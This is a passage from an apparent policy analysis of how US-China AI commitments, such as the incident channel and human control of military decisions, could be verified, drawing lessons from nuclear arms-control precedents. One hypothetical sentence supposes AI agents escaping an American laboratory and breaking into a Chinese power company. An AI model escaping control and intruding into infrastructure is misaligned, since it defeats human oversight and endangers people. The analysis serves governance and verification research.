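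The treaty's history also suggests some lessons for drafting a compute cap. Because nobody can predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two sides agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. A compute cap would need less tolerance for accidents, since a developer can stop a run when it reaches the limit, but it would still need a margin for measurement error. The nuclear limit took effect almost two years after the signing, and the United States used the time to test new warheads at two to seven times the threshold. With two years' notice, AI developers could train very large models before a cap took effect and keep them.

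The parallel between nuclear tests and AI training runs fails at several points. Seismic stations around the world readily detect any 150-kiloton explosion, so the dispute in the 1980s was only about how large the explosions were. A state has to find a secret training run before it can measure the run's size. An explosion also happens all at once, whereas a developer can pause a training run, move it or divide it among several sites.

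Calibration would also become outdated faster, because a data centre's owner can install new chips or more efficient software within months, while the rock under Kazakhstan will change little in a century. The capability that can be achieved with a given number of FLOPs also rises every year, whereas a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States began fitting the locks in the early 1960s, partly because it kept many weapons on allies' territory. It then told the Soviet Union about them. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have started a war that killed millions of Americans, so the United States benefited if Soviet weapons had good locks too.

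Accounts differ on how much the United States disclosed. Bucknall and colleagues write that it shared basic designs, and that early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes it sharing only the general concept of the lock. If the concept was enough for the Soviet Union, a government could help a rival with AI safeguards by publishing an idea, whereas a need for designs would make the precedent bolder but harder to repeat.

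It is also unclear how much the disclosure changed Soviet practice. Moscow already kept its warheads under strict political control and had its own reasons to invent locks.

Ding mainly argues that the complexity of a safety technology affects whether states can share it. An engineer can describe a simple lock in a speech. Engineers built later locks deep into the warhead, and explaining how to install one could reveal how the warhead worked. Much of the necessary knowledge was also tacit. Engineers had learned it by practice and could pass it on only by working closely with the other side. Ding therefore expects states to share complex safety technology only when their scientists already trust each other.

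This helps to explain why the United States later withheld similar help from China and Pakistan, but there are other explanations. The fear about Pakistan's readiness that RAND describes could have stopped that transfer even if the technology had been simple. American law also restricted the release of weapons information, and relations with China were poor after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. These causes are hard to separate with so few cases.

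### A device that shows only a light

Nuclear inspectors could identify a warhead by its radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal the design. An information barrier therefore takes the measurement inside a sealed box and shows only whether the object is a warhead, for example with a green light for yes or a red light for no.

Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway does not, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping Norway acquire them. The engineers therefore had a real secret to protect, even though the two countries are close allies.

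Britain and Norway built a prototype and tried it in Norway in 2009, in an exercise that simulated dismantling a nuclear weapon. The Norwegians played the country with nuclear weapons and the British played the inspectors, so each team had to see the problem from the other side. The teams used radioactive cobalt in place of a warhead. A later version of the device was designed to confirm that an object contained weapons-grade plutonium.

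Neither country would accept a box the other had built in secret, so the engineers designed it together and kept the electronics simple enough for both sides to examine. This is encouraging evidence that a state with a secret can design an instrument with a state that doesn't know the secret. It does not show that the box would survive an attack by a hostile government, since neither side had a strong reason to plant a hidden flaw.

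From 1996 to 2002, American and Russian experts worked with the IAEA on equipment that could check classified nuclear material without revealing its shape or composition. They built working demonstrations, but the two governments never put the equipment into service.

A sealed facility for recomputing AI workloads would follow the same principle, but it would need far more complicated electronics than a box that compares a radiation measurement with a fixed standard.

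### Laboratories that worked together

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left behind a huge stock of nuclear material, poorly guarded buildings and thousands of weapons scientists who were no longer paid reliably. American and Russian officials both feared that terrorists or other states would get the material. In early 1992 the heads of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited one another, and their staff soon began working together.

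They installed fences, radiation detectors and accounting systems, and from 1994 an agreement on warhead safety and security let specialists from both sides discuss more sensitive subjects. The specialists agreed in advance on what they could reveal and concentrated on procedures and general techniques rather than weapon designs. Some had already met during the Joint Verification Experiment, which gave the later work a foundation that, by Ding's argument, it needed.

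The warhead agreement ended in 2005. In 2013 Russia let the main agreement covering American assistance expire, partly because it no longer wanted to be treated as an aid recipient. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, it stopped most of the remaining work on securing nuclear material. By then the danger of theft had fallen but not disappeared, and the equipment still worked, but the cooperation had lost its political support.

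American and Chinese nuclear laboratories also cooperated, for a shorter time. From 1994 to 1999 they discussed how to protect nuclear material and verify arms control. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos, one of the American weapons laboratories, took part. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), he remembers China as a latecomer that was eager to learn and the United States as the leader in every part of the field. Suspicion ended the exchange, amid a congressional report that accused China of stealing American nuclear secrets.

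### What would carry over to AI?

The joint work went furthest where the technology was simple, both sides gained, each could reproduce the results, and leaders were willing to defend the cooperation at home. These cases are few, and people remember them partly because they succeeded, so they are better for learning what helps than for estimating the chance of success. The table applies these conditions to AI.

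| Condition | Compute monitoring | Joint red teaming | Shared technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple technology | Chip counts and power meters, but not sealed recomputation | Fixed tests, but less so skilled attacks | Incident forms and test software, but not chip devices |
| Benefit to both sides | Yes, if both want a cap | Strongest for accidents and terrorist misuse | Strongest for defences against terrorists |
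| Results both can reproduce | Yes, for a known run at a declared site | Yes, for open-weight models | Yes, for public software, but hard for sealed hardware |
| Political backing needed | High, because inspectors enter sensitive buildings | Moderate for public models, high for closed ones | Low for published standards, high for chip devices |

Compute monitoring has the closest precedent. States could run the joint calibration experiment described above with existing meters and counting methods, but a successful measurement at a declared site might be mistaken for proof that a whole agreement was verifiable. CORRTEX had the same weakness. Governments would also need to choose carefully who judged the results. Van der Vink and Paine blame much of the delay over nuclear testing on a conflict of interest, since the institutions that assessed verification also opposed further limits. If a government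 relied on its largest AI developers to decide whether a compute cap could be verified, it would risk the same conflict of interest.

Joint red teaming is less like the precedents. Two teams can run the same questions on the same open-weight model and compare the answers, much as both sides measured the same explosions. But finding new attacks depends on tacit skill, and a team that demonstrates its best methods reveals them to the other. Ding's argument suggests starting with fixed tests and leaving skilled attacks until the testers know one another well. The laboratory exchanges with Russia and China also suggest testing for dangers that come from outside both governments. A shared test of whether models help terrorists is easier to defend at home than one of whether they can break into a power grid.

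The shared safeguards most like the early nuclear lock are incident forms and ways of securing model weights. One side can describe the idea in public and the other can build its own version, so neither has to trust the other's hardware. A device that monitors AI chips is more like the later locks, because its designers would need to understand both the chips and the ways to defeat the device. Joint design would help, as it did for Britain and Norway, but they could make their box simple and had little reason to sabotage it.

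Some safeguards would also survive a breakdown in relations better than others. The United States could not take back what it had told the Soviet Union about locks, but Russia could stop American specialists from visiting its laboratories. If relations between two AI powers collapsed, published software, standards and test methods would likewise remain useful, while meters and inspectors at a data centre would provide no new information once the host shut them out.

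## What have the United States and China agreed, and could it be checked?

By late November 2026 the leaders of the United States and China had promised to talk about AI, to open a channel for AI incidents and to keep humans in charge of certain military decisions. Both governments have put some of these promises in writing, while the evidence for the others is what American officials said afterwards. The two countries had not agreed to let inspectors or meters into each other's data centres, or to accept any limit on AI training.

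### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and their accounts differed. The White House said the two sides had discussed their approaches to AI safety and that the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its officials had objected to American restrictions on the Chinese AI industry.

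Six months later, at a meeting in Lima, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not define human control or say how either side would demonstrate it. The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports that little further cooperation followed until 2026.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

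President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. During the visit his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. Guo described its purpose more broadly, as making AI serve human progress and the well-being of other countries.

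The two governments also described the summit as a whole differently. Liu (2026) compared their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and found that Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine. Liu called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity may be enough for a trade truce, but verifying compliance with a rule requires both sides to agree on what the rule means.

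### The incident channel and dialogue, September 2026

Bessent met China's economic chief, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Afterwards he said that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The Chinese state news agency called the exchanges candid and constructive in a report carried by China Daily (2026).

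Xi arrived in Washington three days later. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments were discussing guardrails while Trump publicly rejected them. On 24 September Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China agreed, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). Xi told him the same day that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", which neither confirms nor contradicts Trump's claim that China agreed.

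Both governments then published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral communication channel for "AI incidents" |

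"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text did not include this. The difference matters little as long as both sides mean the same technology, but one side could later argue that an ordinary AI system was not "super intelligence" and that an accident involving it fell outside the agreement.

A bigger problem is that the White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Stephen Wu, an investor who spoke to AFP, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end of the line.

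The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He said they also expected to exchange practices for keeping human judgment in command. These were one side's forecasts and did not commit either government to test anything. In the same speech, Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences,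 according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Beijing's account called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but did not mention American chip controls. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" the incident system, a weaker commitment than the September promise to "establish" a channel. The system's scope and operation were still unclear.

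The leaders' conversation might count as the exchange due in November, because the September texts do not specify who must attend an exchange or what it must cover.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed on human involvement in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might not.

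The public evidence for this agreement is Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of it in the written statements released after the talks. According to a Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account referred to human control of AI in general but named no limits on military systems. Xi may well have agreed in the meeting, but China could later deny having accepted Bessent's wording.

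Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The leaders planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What would count as a breach?

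The promises differ in how much they require and in what a violation would look like from outside.

| Commitment | What it requires | What would breach it | What could show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | People decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Letting an AI system order a launch | A defector, leaked plans or intercepted messages |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | Exchanging views, with the next exchange due by or in November | Refusing to meet | Both sides would know at once |
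| Incident channel, September 2026 | Setting up a way to communicate, with no stated duty to report anything | Never opening the channel or, arguably, never answering | Unanswered messages |
| Exchange of testing practices, expected in November 2026 | Nothing yet | If it becomes a promise, holding back methods or sharing useless ones | Trying the methods on open-weight models |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026, by Bessent's account | A human takes part before a major operation starts | Letting AI start one alone | The same as for nuclear weapons, and perhaps captured equipment |
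| The "protocol" of May and "joint guardrails" of November 2026 | Nothing specific yet | Impossible to say | Nothing, until the two governments write the rules |

No method available today could verify either promise about human control of weapons. Compute monitoring would barely help, because a military computer running a finished model would not need a large data centre. A fingerprint of the model would show which weights the computer used, but not whether an officer had to approve its orders first. To check that, inspectors would need to examine the command system, which would teach them how to disrupt it. Even if a government allowed this, its engineers could change the software after the inspectors left.

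Intelligence agencies might learn of a violation from an informer but be unable to publish the evidence, and the clearest proof could come only after an attack.

The promise about military decisions is also too vague to test. Centrum.cz asks whether one approval for a whole operation would be enough or whether a commander would have to confirm each strike. Suppose an AI system proposes 200 targets and the operation must start within an hour. A human would be involved whether an officer approved the entire list with one signature or confirmed each target separately. Separate confirmation would leave 18 seconds per target, which is hardly enough time to notice a mistake.

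TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported in late November that neither government had publicly explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

An unverifiable promise can still be believable if a state would want to keep it anyway. No leader has an obvious reason to let a machine start a nuclear war, so keeping the 2024 promise requires little of either side. The temptation to let machines decide is stronger in conventional war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their enemies. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could start relying on a machine's recommendations. Verification would therefore be more useful for Bessent's promise than for Biden's, but it would be at least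 as hard, because far more weapons and decisions would need checking.

### Checking the incident channel

The incident channel is much easier to check. The two sides could exchange test messages every week, and each would know if the other failed to reply. Testing would be worthwhile because earlier lines between the two governments have worked unevenly. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

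A working hotline would not guarantee honest reporting. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, the September texts would not clearly require the United States to tell China. If China noticed the intrusion, it could use the hotline to ask whether the attack was deliberate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP, made a similar point when he called a hotline "a step in the right direction", since neither government now has a clear way to reassure the other.

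If the two sides did agree on a duty to report incidents, a government might still hide one in the hope that the victim would never trace it. If the victim had a 20 percent chance of tracing each incident, a government that hid one would usually escape detection, but a government that hid ten would face an 89 percent chance of having at least one traced (1 − 0.8^10). The duty would therefore discourage repeated concealment more than a single instance. It would do nothing about accidents that stayed inside a laboratory, because there would be no foreign victim to notice them.

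The governments also depend on their companies for information. Without a comprehensive federal disclosure rule, an American company might not report an incident, and an official could then truthfully say that the government knew of none. Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies told The Straits Times that the plan was missing private-sector involvement.

The exchange of testing practices would fall between the channel and the military promises in how easily it could be checked. Each side could try the other's methods on open-weight models and see whether they found real faults. But it could not tell from this whether the other side used the same methods on its closed models or delayed the release of models that failed.

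None of the six entries in the table mentions a number of chips, a quantity of FLOP or a particular model, so chip registers, power meters and recomputation cannot yet be used to check them. The promises to meet and to answer messages are the easiest to confirm, but they also restrict AI development the least.

### The limits each government has set

American officials openly oppose global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At the APEC summit, Trump told the other leaders that the United States would oppose "globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, in remarks that The Daily Jagran (2026) published. He also said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

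Trump announced the joint guardrails the day after he rejected both global rules and control. The announcement is consistent with rejecting global rules if he objects only to rules that many countries make together. It is harder to reconcile with rejecting control, because any guardrail worth verifying would control something.

China is more willing to discuss international governance. In July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries there. But Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up with the United States, and most forms of joint slowdown could do that. An equal cap on training compute, for example, would leave American companies with the more powerful models they had already built, so Xi might reject it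 for keeping Chinese companies behind. Trump might also reject it because it would restrain American companies.

Export controls add to the suspicion. The United States announced its new limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China threatened countermeasures the next day. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few while building up their own supply. Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none. Chinese commentators argue that more controls will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency, according to Asia Times. If they are right, the controls will gradually reduce what the United States can learn about China's computing from American sales records.

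The third dispute is about copying. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to train their models on the output of leading American ones. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies said the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness", and China called the accusation "groundless".

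This dispute affects joint red teaming because testers and companies that want to copy a model both send it thousands of questions and study its answers. If Chinese testers asked for access to a closed American model, American officials would have to consider whether the answers could help train a Chinese one. Limiting the number and type of questions would reduce the risk but make the test less thorough.

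### What scientists and laboratory staff ask for

Groups outside government have asked for much more. Leading scientists from China and Western countries meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Venice in September 2024, they called for agreements to prepare for AI emergencies, for developers to show that powerful models are safe before deploying them, and for independent research on safety and verification, including ways to check safety claims made by developers and perhaps by other states.

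The September 2026 incident channel partly answers the first request. Bessent's proposed exchange of testing practices relates to the second, but would not require any developer to prove anything. The September texts contain no joint programme of verification research, a notable omission because such a programme would not require either country to slow down. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together.

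In July 2026, staff at AI laboratories published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei made a similar appeal in September along with his proposal for embedded evaluators. Some American politicians want to go further. Representative Yassamin Ansari wrote in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

### Could the talks lead to verified limits?

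Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues that the two countries could set up an alert system before they trust each other, as long as they recognise that both are vulnerable. He suggests that they name contacts, agree on how to classify incidents and write emergency procedures, so that each can establish the facts before it misjudges the other's intentions. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, expects more substantial agreements only after trust has grown, and thinks later meetings could address AI weapons and the copying of models. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

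Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, thinks Trump feels able to approve discussions because he is confident that the United States is ahead. But Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Harjani thinks the alert system is easily achievable but expects it to do little to reduce competition, because companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage.

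These views conflict less than they appear to, because Sun and Harjani describe a better way to communicate in a crisis, while Chan describes a treaty that limits what each country builds. The two countries could agree to the first without ever agreeing to the second. A hotline helps both as soon as it works and requires almost nothing of them, whereas a cap requires each to give up something valuable and let the other check that it has.

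Chan's explanation also suggests that talks may not easily lead to equal limits. If the United States is willing to talk because it is ahead, it may become less willing as China catches up, but China is unlikely to accept such limits while it is behind.

A gradual approach would also take time. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty took 16 years to enter into force, and algorithmic progress would probably make a compute cap useless much sooner than that. A serious accident might persuade the two governments to move faster. Liao expects AI mistakes in war to keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

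There is still a reasonable case for continuing the talks. Officials who have already agreed on what counts as an incident, exchanged test messages and compared evaluation methods would have less to work out if their leaders suddenly wanted a stricter agreement. They could also begin joint verification research without first deciding whether to cap anything.

Sun judges success by whether officials can turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements that no longer need a president to settle every dispute. Defining what counts as an incident and naming an office at each end of the channel would be a good start. If the December meeting produces only another promise to keep talking, Chan's forecast will look more likely.
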